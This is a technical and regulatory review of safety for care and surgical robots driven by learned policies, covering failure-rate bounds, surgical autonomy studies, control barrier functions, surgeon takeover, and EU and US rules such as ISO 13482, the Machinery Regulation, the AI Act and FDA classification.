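These calculations assume that runs are independent, which is rarely true of trials with people. If all 96 *SkinGrip* trials had been independent and free of injury, the bound would be 3.1%. But each of the 12 participants took part in eight trials. If injury depended entirely on the person, for example on how fragile their skin was, the trials would amount to only 12 independent observations and the bound would be 22%. The correct bound would probably lie between the two. The problem is worse for the benchmark, because all its runs use one body on one bed.

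*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, a record without failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A likely reason is that an engineer would also see an unbroken run of successes if the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

### Why a change restarts the count

The 3/n bound applies to one fixed policy. After retraining, a network that handles elbows better may handle shoulders worse, so the old runs are weak evidence about the new version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software, and says that carrying evidence over between versions of a learned component is probably infeasible. If run 29,000 reveals a failure and the engineers retrain the policy to fix it, they have a better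 policy but must start counting clean runs again from zero. *Physical AI* notes that changing how often the controller runs, or how many past images it receives, also changes the system under test.

The bound also applies to one population. The overall failure rate is an average over groups of people:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each w is a group's share of the runs and each p is its failure rate. Suppose a robot completes 10,000 runs without a failure, 100 of them with people who have contractures. The overall bound is 0.03%, but the bound for people with contractures is 3%, because only their 100 runs count towards it. If no runs had included them, the test would put no bound on their failure rate. Drug researchers face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the rule separately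 to age and sex groups.

Engineers can sometimes reuse part of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does this for self-driving cars that move to a new setting. In its worked example, 200 clean scenarios in the new setting raise confidence that the car meets its target from 80% to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9%. The calculation also needs a prior belief that the car will do no worse in the new setting. A bathing robot that moves from healthy volunteers to frail patients will probably do worse.

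A simple force stop beneath the policy can be tested by pressing the robot's hand against a force gauge. At ten seconds a press, 30,000 presses take about three and a half days. Much like the SARA shield's proof, the results still apply after the policy is retrained, unless the new policy presses in ways the test didn't cover, such as faster or with a different part of the arm.

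## Surgical robots that act on learned policies

Surgical robots have to cut, pierce and burn the body, which care robots are meant to leave unharmed. For now, a surgeon nearly always decides where. *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (Science Friday, 2025) reports that almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, with surgeons controlling their movements. Usually the surgeon moves handles at a console, and the instruments copy those movements inside the patient. Surgeons in hospitals still controlled the operation in September 2026, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). Surgeons even operated the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs that summer (Cockerill, 2026, *World First*).

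A learned policy takes over the surgeon's hand movements. It receives the camera image and outputs the next motion of the instruments itself.

Researchers use a scale from 0 to 5 to describe how the surgeon and robot divide the work. The level names below come from *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, and the descriptions of levels 1 to 5 follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

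| Level | Name | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Improves dexterity while the surgeon keeps complete control |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | Carries out a subtask under supervision |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Performs whole tasks while a surgeon watches and can step in |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with little intervention |
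| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without a human |

The thoracic surgery review puts 86% of the surgical robots cleared in the United States at autonomy level 1 and 6% at level 3. It uses the version of the scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed clearances from 2015 to 2023. But *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, so the numbers mean little without the definitions of the levels.

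A high level of autonomy doesn't mean that a robot uses a learned policy. *Surgery 4.0* places laser eye surgery at level 4, along with robots that mill bone for implants, because the machine runs a programmed sequence once the surgeon has approved the settings. Engineers can check that sequence before it starts, but a learned policy determines its motions during the operation. For safety, it is more useful to ask who generates the options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result, the four functions listed in the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1, than to ask the robot's level.

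### Why a force limit says little

Gallbladder removal involves cutting the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder. Cutting the main bile duct nearby is a serious injury, but scissors need roughly the same force to cut either duct. A force limit low enough to prevent this injury would therefore also prevent the robot from cutting the cystic duct.

Safety depends instead on where the instrument is, how deep it goes and how tightly it pulls. Force still matters for pulling, because slack tissue is hard to cut cleanly and overstretched tissue tears. But the ISO contact limits come from tests on the outside of the body and do not cover organs. None of the learned policies in this section receives a force reading, so any estimate of tension has to come from images. Nordqvist reports that Intuitive's da Vinci 5 robot has received European clearance for force feedback, but a policy would still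 have to learn how to use that feedback.

### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen et al., 2025) automated part of a gallbladder removal with a da Vinci robot on organs from dead pigs. The robot must close two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, with three clips each and then cut them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim et al., 2026) describes the training data and divides the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to separate the tubes. It then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, returning to a home position after each action, which makes eight tasks. It repeats these eight tasks on the right tube.

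*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a system with two networks. Every three seconds, the first network receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, and outputs the next task in words and a flag for whether something has gone wrong. The second network receives the task or, if the flag is set, a correction, such as an instruction to move the right gripper away. It turns this instruction and the images into about two seconds of motion.

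Both networks learned by imitation. The dataset has more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately started from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then recovered, so the policy has examples of what to do after a mistake.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on eight new gallbladders without anyone intervening in its movements, though people loaded the clips and changed the tools. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one video published with *SRT-H*, the clip applier starts to clip both tubes at once, and a correction makes it clip only one.

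Self-correction works for mistakes the robot can still undo, but scissors can close on the wrong tube in less than three seconds, before the first network issues another instruction. That network chose the right task 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time.

Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%, the upper bound given by the formula for clean runs. Long procedures are demanding because every task has to succeed. A robot that completes each of the 17 tasks 99% of the time would finish all of them only 84% of the time.

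People had also made the task easier. Before collecting the training data, they cut away the tissue around the two tubes until both were clearly visible. They excluded about 10% of the organs because the tubes crossed or the artery branched. A third robot arm held the organ still, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. If the team prepared the test organs in the same way, the result is weak evidence of how the robot would handle unusual anatomy, where a wrong cut is probably most likely. Dead organs also don't bleed or move with breathing. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a comparison that used instruments modified not to clip or cut.

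*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies on pig gallbladders, some of which had the duct and artery in swapped positions or only partly exposed. The policies learned from surgical videos and from robot demonstrations on artificial organs, and the videos substantially improved performance on unfamiliar tissue. But the videos do not record how the instruments moved, so software has to estimate it. The estimated position was wrong by an average of 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 millimetres for scissors, both more than the width of a typical cystic duct. The policy learns from the change in position between frames, so a constant error would cancel out, but a varying one would not.

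### Depth errors and a surgeon who compensates

Policies that rely on cameras often have trouble with depth. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, studied a task usually done by a surgical assistant, who grasps the trailing thread after each stitch and pulls it aside so that it does not slacken or tangle. They trained four policies on 160 demonstrations recorded with a low-cost robot arm, two webcams and a silicone skin pad. Each policy made 20 attempts to grasp a thread that a person held still.

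| Policy | Success, familiar background | Missed because of depth | Success, changed background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 35% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 25% | 40% |
| pi-0 | 75% | 20% | 50% |

In the changed-background trials, the room around the skin pad was visible, whereas a blue surgical drape had covered it during training. Without the drape, Diffusion Policy failed to make a coherent attempt in 90% of trials. The two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and pi-0, did better. A model related to pi-0 that had not been fine-tuned almost never completed a task in the bathing benchmark, so training on the task matters a great deal.

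Training on more demonstrations did not eliminate the depth errors, and removing the side camera raised them to between 40% and 65% of attempts. Kim and colleagues' robot also has extra cameras on its instruments to help it judge depth. Instead of adding cameras, *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) trains a network to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from the endoscope's two lenses.

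In a live trial, a surgeon sewed five rows of five stitches on a silicone pad with pi-0 as the assistant. The robot handled 23 of the 25 stitches (92%). It failed on the fifth stitch of two rows, each time with the gripper so far off that the surgeon had to put down an instrument to correct it.

The live figure is higher than the 75% in the controlled test partly because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as people do with human assistants. It therefore reflects the combined performance of the surgeon and the robot. Wang and colleagues did not measure how hard the robot pulled, and they point out that silicone can't reproduce the way tissue responds to tension. The gripper touches only thread, but a hard pull could still tear a stitch out of the tissue.

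### Removing an appendix from live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran a learned policy in living animals. Most keyhole surgery still uses hand-held instruments, and nobody records how they move. The team attached a small sensor unit to the shaft of each instrument to measure its tilt, roll, depth and jaw opening. A surgeon then used these instruments on four live rabbits, producing 849 training demonstrations.

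Using two robot arms, the team attempted the operation on four other live rabbits. The surgeon positioned the instruments, handed control to the policy, pressed a key to indicate which stage the operation had reached, and could take control back at any time. In three animals, the policy grasped and lifted the appendix and cut it with electric current, which took 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safeguard on the arm's joints stopped the arm at the hand-over, before the policy had moved anything, and the team finished the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

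The surgeon had to choose the stage because the stage-recognition network agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In terms of the four functions, the policy generated and executed the motions, while the surgeon selected the stage and monitored the result. Yee and colleagues claim only shared autonomy for this system.

Ordinary code let the electric current flow only if the policy's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. The jaw was closed at every reading during the 10.8 seconds of cutting. Engineers can test rules like these separately from the network, as they can with a force stop. But the rules check only that the jaw is closed, not whether it has closed on the right tissue.

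The team also monitored the trocars, the narrow tubes through which instruments enter the abdomen. An instrument has to pivot where it passes through the abdominal wall to avoid pulling on it. Under the policy, the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the pivot point, and the system would have stopped at 5 millimetres. Three successful operations are still very few. By the same formula as before, the failure rate could be as high as 63%.

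### Lower error on recorded data, less safe behaviour

Yee and colleagues chose their policy by testing 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 runs each. They also measured the usual training score, the average difference between the policy's actions and the surgeon's on recordings held back from training. The two measures gave conflicting results. The table shows the results of retraining more and more of the network that processes the images. A violation means the instrument strayed more than 10 millimetres from its pivot point, which happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into a surface.

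| Blocks of the image network retrained | Error on recorded data | Runs with a violation | Runs that reached and gripped the tissue without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The error fell at every step, while violations rose from one run in 16 to 11.

This can happen because a test on recordings does not include the consequences of the policy's mistakes. At each moment of the recorded operation, the test compares the policy's answer with what the surgeon did, and the next moment begins with the instrument where the surgeon put it. On the robot, the instrument starts each action from wherever the policy's previous action left it.

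Suppose one policy errs by 1 millimetre at every step, alternately to the left and to the right. Its average error is 1 millimetre, and it stays within 1 millimetre of the intended path. Another policy goes 0.2 millimetres too deep at every step. Its average error is a fifth as large, but after 50 steps it could be 10 millimetres too deep. It might detect and correct the drift, but the surgeon's recordings contain few examples of an instrument in the wrong place from which it could learn to do so. The recovery demonstrations in the gallbladder data address this problem.

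The recordings can also contain errors. In the first version of the sensor unit, depth readings arrived about a third of a second later than tilt readings. When the team trained a policy without correcting this delay, its error on recorded data fell from 0.148 to 0.138, but it lifted the tissue properly in only 19% of runs, down from 81%. Its error probably fell because the test recordings had the same delay, which the policy had learned to reproduce.

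The network's error on recorded data can also fail to reflect how the robot uses the network. The chosen policy carries out three actions from each chunk before predicting again. When the team had it carry out only one, violations rose from 19% to 69%, even though the network and its error on recorded data were unchanged.

High error is not a sign of safety. GR00T-H, a large medical model, had the highest error, 0.184, and violations in only 12% of runs, but it never closed the robot's jaws on tissue. Yee and colleagues therefore selected for runs that made progress without a violation.

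The evidence is limited because nobody fitted the simulated tissue to a real specimen, and only the winning design was tested on the real robot. That design had violations in 19% of simulated runs but none in about 18 minutes on a rabbit cadaver, so the simulator's percentages are not real failure rates. The ranking of designs could also differ on living tissue. Even so, low error on recorded data should not be used as evidence that a policy is safe. For the live operations, the team instead used held-back recordings to check for specific events, such as whether the policy would have switched on the current at the wrong time. This is a better use of recordings, but it still can't show where the policy's own actions would lead.

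### Control barrier functions in one dimension

A control barrier function is a way to enforce limits on place and depth whatever the policy proposes. Imagine a tool that moves along a straight line towards a blood vessel and must stay at least 2 millimetres away. If x is the distance to the vessel in millimetres, the barrier function is

b(x) = x − 2

It is positive while the tool is safe and zero at the boundary. The rule is that b may shrink only in proportion to its current value:

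db/dt ≥ −γb

If the vessel stays still, db/dt is the tool's velocity u, which is negative when the tool approaches. The rule then becomes u ≥ −γ(x − 2). With γ set to 2 per second, the permitted approach speed falls as the tool gets closer.

| Distance to the vessel | Value of b | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm/s |
| 7 mm | 5 mm | 10 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm/s |
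| 2 mm | 0 | 0 |

If the policy commands 10 millimetres a second, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the tool is 7 millimetres away. It then replaces the command with the nearest one that satisfies the rule. From that point b decays as 5e^(−2t), so it is about 0.7 millimetres after one second and never reaches zero. The SARA shield brakes along a path it has already checked, whereas this filter only adjusts the command.

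The proof depends on the vessel keeping still. If breathing pushes it towards the tool at 3 millimetres a second and the policy keeps pressing forward, b settles at −1.5, which leaves only half a millimetre between them. A robust version allows for such errors by adding their largest possible size E to the rule:

u ≥ −γb + E

With E set to 3 millimetres a second, the tool stops advancing 3.5 millimetres from the vessel, and the 2-millimetre margin holds as long as the vessel moves no faster than E.

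The choice of γ matters because a real controller sends commands at intervals. At ten commands per second, any γ above 10 lets the tool cross the boundary before the next command arrives.

### Adding the barrier to a learned surgical policy

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put a robust filter of this kind on top of policies trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation, as well as a conventional path follower. At each step the filter picks the command a closest to the policy's own command that satisfies

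∇b · (f(s) + g(s)a) − |∇b|E + γb(s) ≥ 0

Here, s is the position and orientation of the instrument's tip, and ∇b describes how b changes as the tip moves. A small neural network trained on 100 demonstrations per task provides the functions f and g, which model how the instrument responds to commands. E is the largest error in the network's predicted motion, and the filter also allows for an error in the predicted position. A second barrier keeps the instrument near states that occur in the demonstrations, where the learned model should be accurate.

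Under the theorem, the tip never enters the forbidden zone if the instrument starts in a safe position and the model's errors stay within the measured bounds. The model covers the instrument's motion but not the tissue. The zone is a fixed sphere or cylinder that the researchers define in advance, so if a vessel shifts by 5 millimetres, the filter still protects the vessel's old position. The filter does not protect the shaft behind the tip or tissue that the instrument is stretching.

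The error bounds are another weakness, because they are the largest errors the team observed, and a larger one may occur later. The filter also needs at least one command that satisfies both barriers, and such a command may not exist if the forbidden zone blocks the only route the demonstrations cover.

The team tested three policies on four tasks with two shapes of forbidden zone, running each combination 60 times in simulation. With the filter, the reinforcement learning policy never entered a zone. The imitation policy still entered one in seven of its eight combinations of task and zone shape, in up to 18% of runs. The theorem rules out any entry when its assumptions hold, so at least one of them failed in the simulator.

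The filter can also leave a task unfinished. In the needle-picking task, the imitation policy succeeded in 99% of runs when there was no zone to avoid. With a cylindrical zone and the filter, it entered the zone in 5% of runs and succeeded safely in 12%, so in most runs it neither entered the zone nor picked up the needle. During an operation, the surgeon would have to deal with an instrument stuck beside a vessel.

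On a real da Vinci research robot, the reinforcement learning policy entered the forbidden zone in every trial without the safety filter, but in none of the ten trials with it. The zones had radii of 34 and 40 millimetres. Clipping a gallbladder would need zones a few millimetres across that move with the tissue, because the instrument has to close on one tube while avoiding the one next to it. Hu and colleagues plan to find the zones from camera images. The filter's guarantee would then depend on whether a vision system, probably another learned component, recognises the vessel.

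### When the surgeon has to take over

All these systems are meant to work with a surgeon present, but the surgeon can act as the final safeguard only if there is enough time to react. Yee and colleagues limited their instruments to 50 millimetres a second. At that speed an instrument crosses a 2-millimetre safety margin in 0.04 seconds, before anyone can react, and travels 25 millimetres in half a second. If a surgeon needs one second to notice a mistake and stop the robot, an instrument 2 millimetres from a vessel should move towards it at less than 2 millimetres a second. A barrier function can help by slowing the instrument near the places where a mistake would do the most harm.

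The surgeon's attention is harder to guarantee. In the rabbit operations, the surgeon had to press a key at each stage, which at least required following the procedure, and the policy worked for about half a minute at most. Someone who watches a robot succeed for an hour may respond more slowly. In the suturing trial, the surgeon was busy with both hands and had to put down an instrument to correct the robot. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes systems that shift control between surgeon and robot according to the software's estimate of its own certainty. This could direct the surgeon's attention to difficult moments, but it would also hand over control when there is least time to understand the situation, and it fails if the network gives a wrong output with high estimated certainty.

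The hand-over between surgeon and robot can go wrong in either direction. The one unfinished rabbit operation failed as control passed to the robot, because the surgeon had left one of the robot's arms close to its joint limits. In two of the successful operations, only four of the six measurements checked at the hand-over were within the range of the demonstrations. When control passes back, the surgeon may suddenly receive an instrument that is holding tissue under tension, and a small mismatch between the handles and the instrument could tug on the tissue.

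The table lists suggested actions for the robot while it waits for the surgeon. They are plausible starting points that would need testing on tissue.

| Moment of the stop | Problem with simply freezing | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Scissors open around a tube | Breathing may push tissue against the blades | Back out with the blades open |
| Needle halfway through tissue | Tissue moves and tears around the needle | Keep hold of the needle but yield to the tissue's movement |
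| Gripper stretching an organ | The pull grows as the organ moves | Ease the tension without letting go |
| Electric current on | The burn deepens | Switch off the current first, then hold position |

A robot that can't measure force has difficulty yielding to tissue, so solving the needle problem probably requires better sensors as well as better software.

The gallbladder procedure already has some safer stopping points. After each clip, the instrument returns to its home position and the gripper stops pulling on the gallbladder, so a surgeon could take over without having to finish a cut the robot had started. A robot could also wait at such a point for approval before every irreversible step, which would add little time in a procedure with only two cuts.

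Researchers still need to measure how long a surgeon takes to gain control in emergencies between these points. They could measure this by introducing an error at an unexpected moment in a long procedure on animal tissue, and also record how far the instrument travels and how much damage it does before the surgeon has control. Yee and colleagues report that the surgeon could take control at any moment, but not how long it would have taken.

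## Rules for care robots in homes and care facilities

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law written for a single robot arm that feeds people, helps them dress and combs their hair. The rules depend mainly on what the company says the arm is for and, in Europe, also on whether a learned component performs a safety function. Two companies could sell identical arms, one as household help and one as an aid for a disability, and answer to different regulators.

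### What ISO 13482 requires on contact

The main international safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers in particular mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots such as exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. A feeding arm clamped to a dining table does not clearly fit any of these types. The standard covers physical contact between robots and people, but excludes industrial robots and medical devices.

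For each hazard, the manufacturer first tries to remove it by design, then adds safeguards, and finally warns the user about the remaining risk. For a feeding arm, the manufacturer might use a silicone fork, make the arm stop when the force reaches 1 newton, and instruct the user to sit upright.

The 2014 edition gives little numerical guidance. It warns that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed when it was published. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 came two years later and were written for factories.

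It is more useful on autonomy, where it requires that the robot's wrong decisions not create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer can meet this requirement by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the effect of a wrong one. Limiting the effect is usually more practical for a learned policy, because a cap on force or position error can stay the same after retraining, while the manufacturer has to restart the count of test runs without a failure.

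ISO circulated a draft of the second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), for comment in August 2024 and registered the final draft in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the final draft as awaiting formal approval. The certification company Intertek already advertises a webinar on an "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but ISO's catalogue shows no published second edition, so the 2014 edition remains current.

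The new edition would suit the arm better. It covers stationary robots as well as mobile and wearable ones, and professional as well as personal services, so it applies in both nursing homes and private homes. It still excludes industrial and medical robots.

The 2024 draft has separate clauses for collisions and for physical contact during interaction. It defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits, and a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk. Neither definition includes a number, so the manufacturer has to work out, for example, how hard a robot may press a fork on a person's tongue.

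The draft sets stricter requirements for the reliability of safety functions. The engineer rates the severity of the possible harm, its probability, and the chance that the person could avoid it. Someone who cannot turn their head has almost no chance of avoiding a fork, so a force stop on a feeding arm may have to be more reliable than the same stop on a factory arm.

Other parts of the draft fit the arm less well. Its clause on joint injuries covers assistance beyond a person's range of motion, but it is in the chapter on wearable robots. A dressing arm is not wearable, though it can also overstretch a stiff shoulder when it pulls a sleeve. Its manufacturer would have to identify this hazard in its own risk assessment.

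### The criticism from outside the committee

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that safety in a home depends on how the robot and the person affect each other. The robot changes what the person does, which changes what the robot perceives and does next. In his view, the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but has no binding pass criteria or test methods for the hazards this relationship creates.

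He also asks whose body and behaviour count as normal. Older adults are often the main intended users, but he says the working groups do not systematically include them.

The criticism of the test methods is partly right. The draft has a subclause on verifying and validating autonomous decisions, and Humanoid Intel's *Humanoid Robot Safety* lists a 2020 ISO technical report with test methods for personal care robots. But a manufacturer of a learned feeding robot still lacks an agreed procedure for testing the policy itself, one that sets the number of runs, the kinds of users, the failures to provoke and the pass mark. Lee asks engineers to check whether the robot stays safe across the full range of human states it will meet, which is a sound aim, but he does not propose a test procedure either.

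IEEE Spectrum also criticises the lack of enforcement mechanisms, which a standard is not meant to provide. In Europe, they come from the machinery law described below, and market authorities can order an unsafe product off the market.

The criticism about older adults is harder to answer. The draft tells manufacturers to consider whether some of its reference data suit elderly people and children, but it doesn't supply better data. One of the standards with this warning is ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 metres a second that the SARA shield assumes for human movement. The committee could not have written a force limit for an 85-year-old's forearm, because the pain studies left such people out. It could still require manufacturers to test with the people they name as users and to publish who took part.

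The committee's case for the revision, made before the criticism, is the closest thing to an answer. According to *ISO/PWI 13482*, published by the British standards body BSI, the 2014 edition came out when there was little experience with service robots. It did not adequately address the differences between robot types, and some of its requirements did not match the parts manufacturers could buy. The revision was meant to draw on what companies had learned from certification. These are practical reasons, but companies that have already certified a robot probably know little about using learned policies in robots that touch frail people.

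*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The new edition of ISO 13482 is meant to be such a standard for service robots.

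Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, write a technical file and apply the CE mark without outside review. For a short list of products, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must take part in the assessment. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the outside assessment covers only those systems.

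The two conditions are therefore that the component ensures a safety function and that its behaviour is self-evolving. Under the Regulation, a safety function is a protective measure that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

If a learned policy moves a feeding robot's fork but conventional code stops the arm when the force reaches 1 newton, the code ensures the safety function, so the policy needs no outside assessment. This holds even if the policy keeps learning, as does the rule that chooses how to spear food in Nanavati and colleagues' robot.

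This reasoning works only if the limiter covers the hazard. A stop at 1 newton, for example, does not protect an eye. If the robot relies on a learned face detector to keep the fork away from the eyes, that detector ensures a safety function, even if the technical file doesn't call it one. The force filter that Sun and colleagues (2023) built for dressing would also ensure a safety function if a product relied on it instead of a stop based on measured force.

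The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a frozen network that ensures a safety function. The term could cover only systems that change after sale, which would make a frozen network ordinary software, or it could cover any behaviour that came from training. The narrow reading is closer to the everyday meaning of the words, and it makes some technical sense because a fixed network can build up a test record. But freezing a network does not make it easier to inspect, and a frozen face detector can still miss an unusual face. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before relying on the narrow reading.

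| Design | Does the learned part ensure a safety function? | Outside assessment of the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, conventional limiter covers the hazard | No | Not required |
| Policy that keeps learning, conventional limiter covers the hazard | No | Not required |
| Frozen network decides when to stop or where not to go | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |
| Network that keeps learning decides when to stop or where not to go | Yes | Required |

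The rule encourages manufacturers to put safety functions in simple, testable parts, which is good engineering. But a network that moves a fork into someone's mouth may need no outside assessment, while a learned monitor added to catch the network's mistakes may need one. A company could avoid the cost of assessment by leaving the monitor out, even if no conventional sensor can do the same job.

The Regulation's safety requirements still apply to a self-assessed arm. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. This limit gives less protection with a feeding arm than with a factory arm, because the feeding arm's defined space includes the user's mouth. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that ensures safety functions must record data about its safety decisions. These records must be kept for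 a year and would help investigators after an injury.

The risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The requirements on moving parts also cover psychological stress from interacting with the machine, so a robot that frightens its user could fail them even if it causes no physical injury.

### How the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These requirements include risk management, control of training data, logging, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and robustness. They were due to apply directly to AI in machinery, alongside the Machinery Regulation.

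The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The new wording, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, also calls for these requirements to reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

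The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for about 18 months before the added AI requirements do. An arm that goes on sale in March 2027 will have to meet the Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour, but not the detailed duties on training data.

It is less clear whether the later requirements will apply to a feeding policy. Under the amended AI Act, an AI system is a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A feeding policy assists the user, but a wrong output can send a fork towards an eye, so the policy probably qualifies as a safety component. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises companies to consider realistic failures as well as a system's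 stated purpose.

However, a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment under the law that governs it. The Machinery Regulation requires no such assessment for the arm with a conventional limiter. The policy would then be a safety component but not high-risk, so the new AI requirements would not cover it. If this reading is right, the duties on training data would not apply to the policy steering the fork, even if its training data included nobody with a tremor.

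A notified body that has to assess a learned component will need criteria to assess it against. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The European Union cited the delay in those standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

Duties for stand-alone uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, including emotion recognition, start on a separate date, 2 December 2027. They could affect a care robot that infers its user's mood from their face, even if the policy that moves its arm is not high-risk.

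A care facility is also a workplace, so employment law requires its managers to provide equipment that is safe for staff, including a carer who reaches across the robot's arm to wipe a resident's chin. This duty applies whether or not the robot learns.

### Eating and dressing aids in the United States

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates an eating, dressing or grooming aid as a medical device if its maker intends it for medical purposes. The rule, 21 CFR 890.5050, covers a "daily activity assist device", defined as a modified adaptor or utensil that helps a patient perform a specific function. These aids are in class I, the lowest of three risk classes.

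Manufacturers of these aids do not have to send evidence to the FDA before they start selling. They are also exempt from manufacturing-quality rules, except those on keeping records and handling complaints. They still have to register, list the product, label it truthfully and report serious injuries.

This rule is sensible for a spoon with a bent handle, because the user moves the spoon and stops when it hurts. A robot moves on its own, possibly against someone who cannot pull away. Under this rule, a company could sell a feeding arm with a learned policy for home use before any regulator had seen a force measurement or asked who took part in the tests.

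Under 21 CFR 890.9, a device loses the exemption if its intended use differs from that of existing products of the same type, or if it works through a fundamentally different technology. A motor-driven arm controlled by a neural network is hard to describe as a modified utensil, and there is a good argument that its technology is fundamentally different. If the exemption didn't apply, the company would normally have to show that the arm is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, or ask the FDA to create a new classification.

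A company might argue instead that powered feeders already exist and that the network only changes how the motors receive their commands. The text of the rule does not settle this. The company can ask the FDA in writing how it would classify the product, and should do so before selling a robot that puts a fork in someone's mouth, rather than assume that the exemption applies.

If the company makes no medical claim and sells the arm as a household helper, the arm is a consumer product. Federal law does not generally require approval before sale, but the company must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Certification to UL 3300, a North American standard for service robots, is generally voluntary, though a retailer or insurer may insist on it.

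### When the same arm becomes a medical device

In Europe, a robot's stated purpose can determine whether it is a medical device, because EU law includes products intended to alleviate or compensate for a disability. A robot arm advertised as feeding people who cannot lift their arms comes close to that definition, unlike one advertised as helping around the kitchen. If the feeding use makes the arm a medical device, ISO 13482 no longer covers that use. The standard's 2024 draft still applies to a robot with several intended uses if one of them is within its scope, so a company that advertises both uses may have to meet two sets of standards.

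Many simple aids are in Europe's lowest class of medical device, and their manufacturers usually assess them without outside review. For a device in a higher class, an outside organization called a notified body reviews it, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would then also apply to a learned safety component from 2 August 2028. Surgical robots go through a more demanding review, which the next section covers.

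New functions can also make the arm a medical device. A program that times bites for comfort probably has no medical purpose. If the company adds a throat sensor and says it detects aspiration in people with swallowing disorders, the arm monitors a medical condition. The arm would probably also have a medical purpose if the company claimed that combing exercises restore movement after a stroke.

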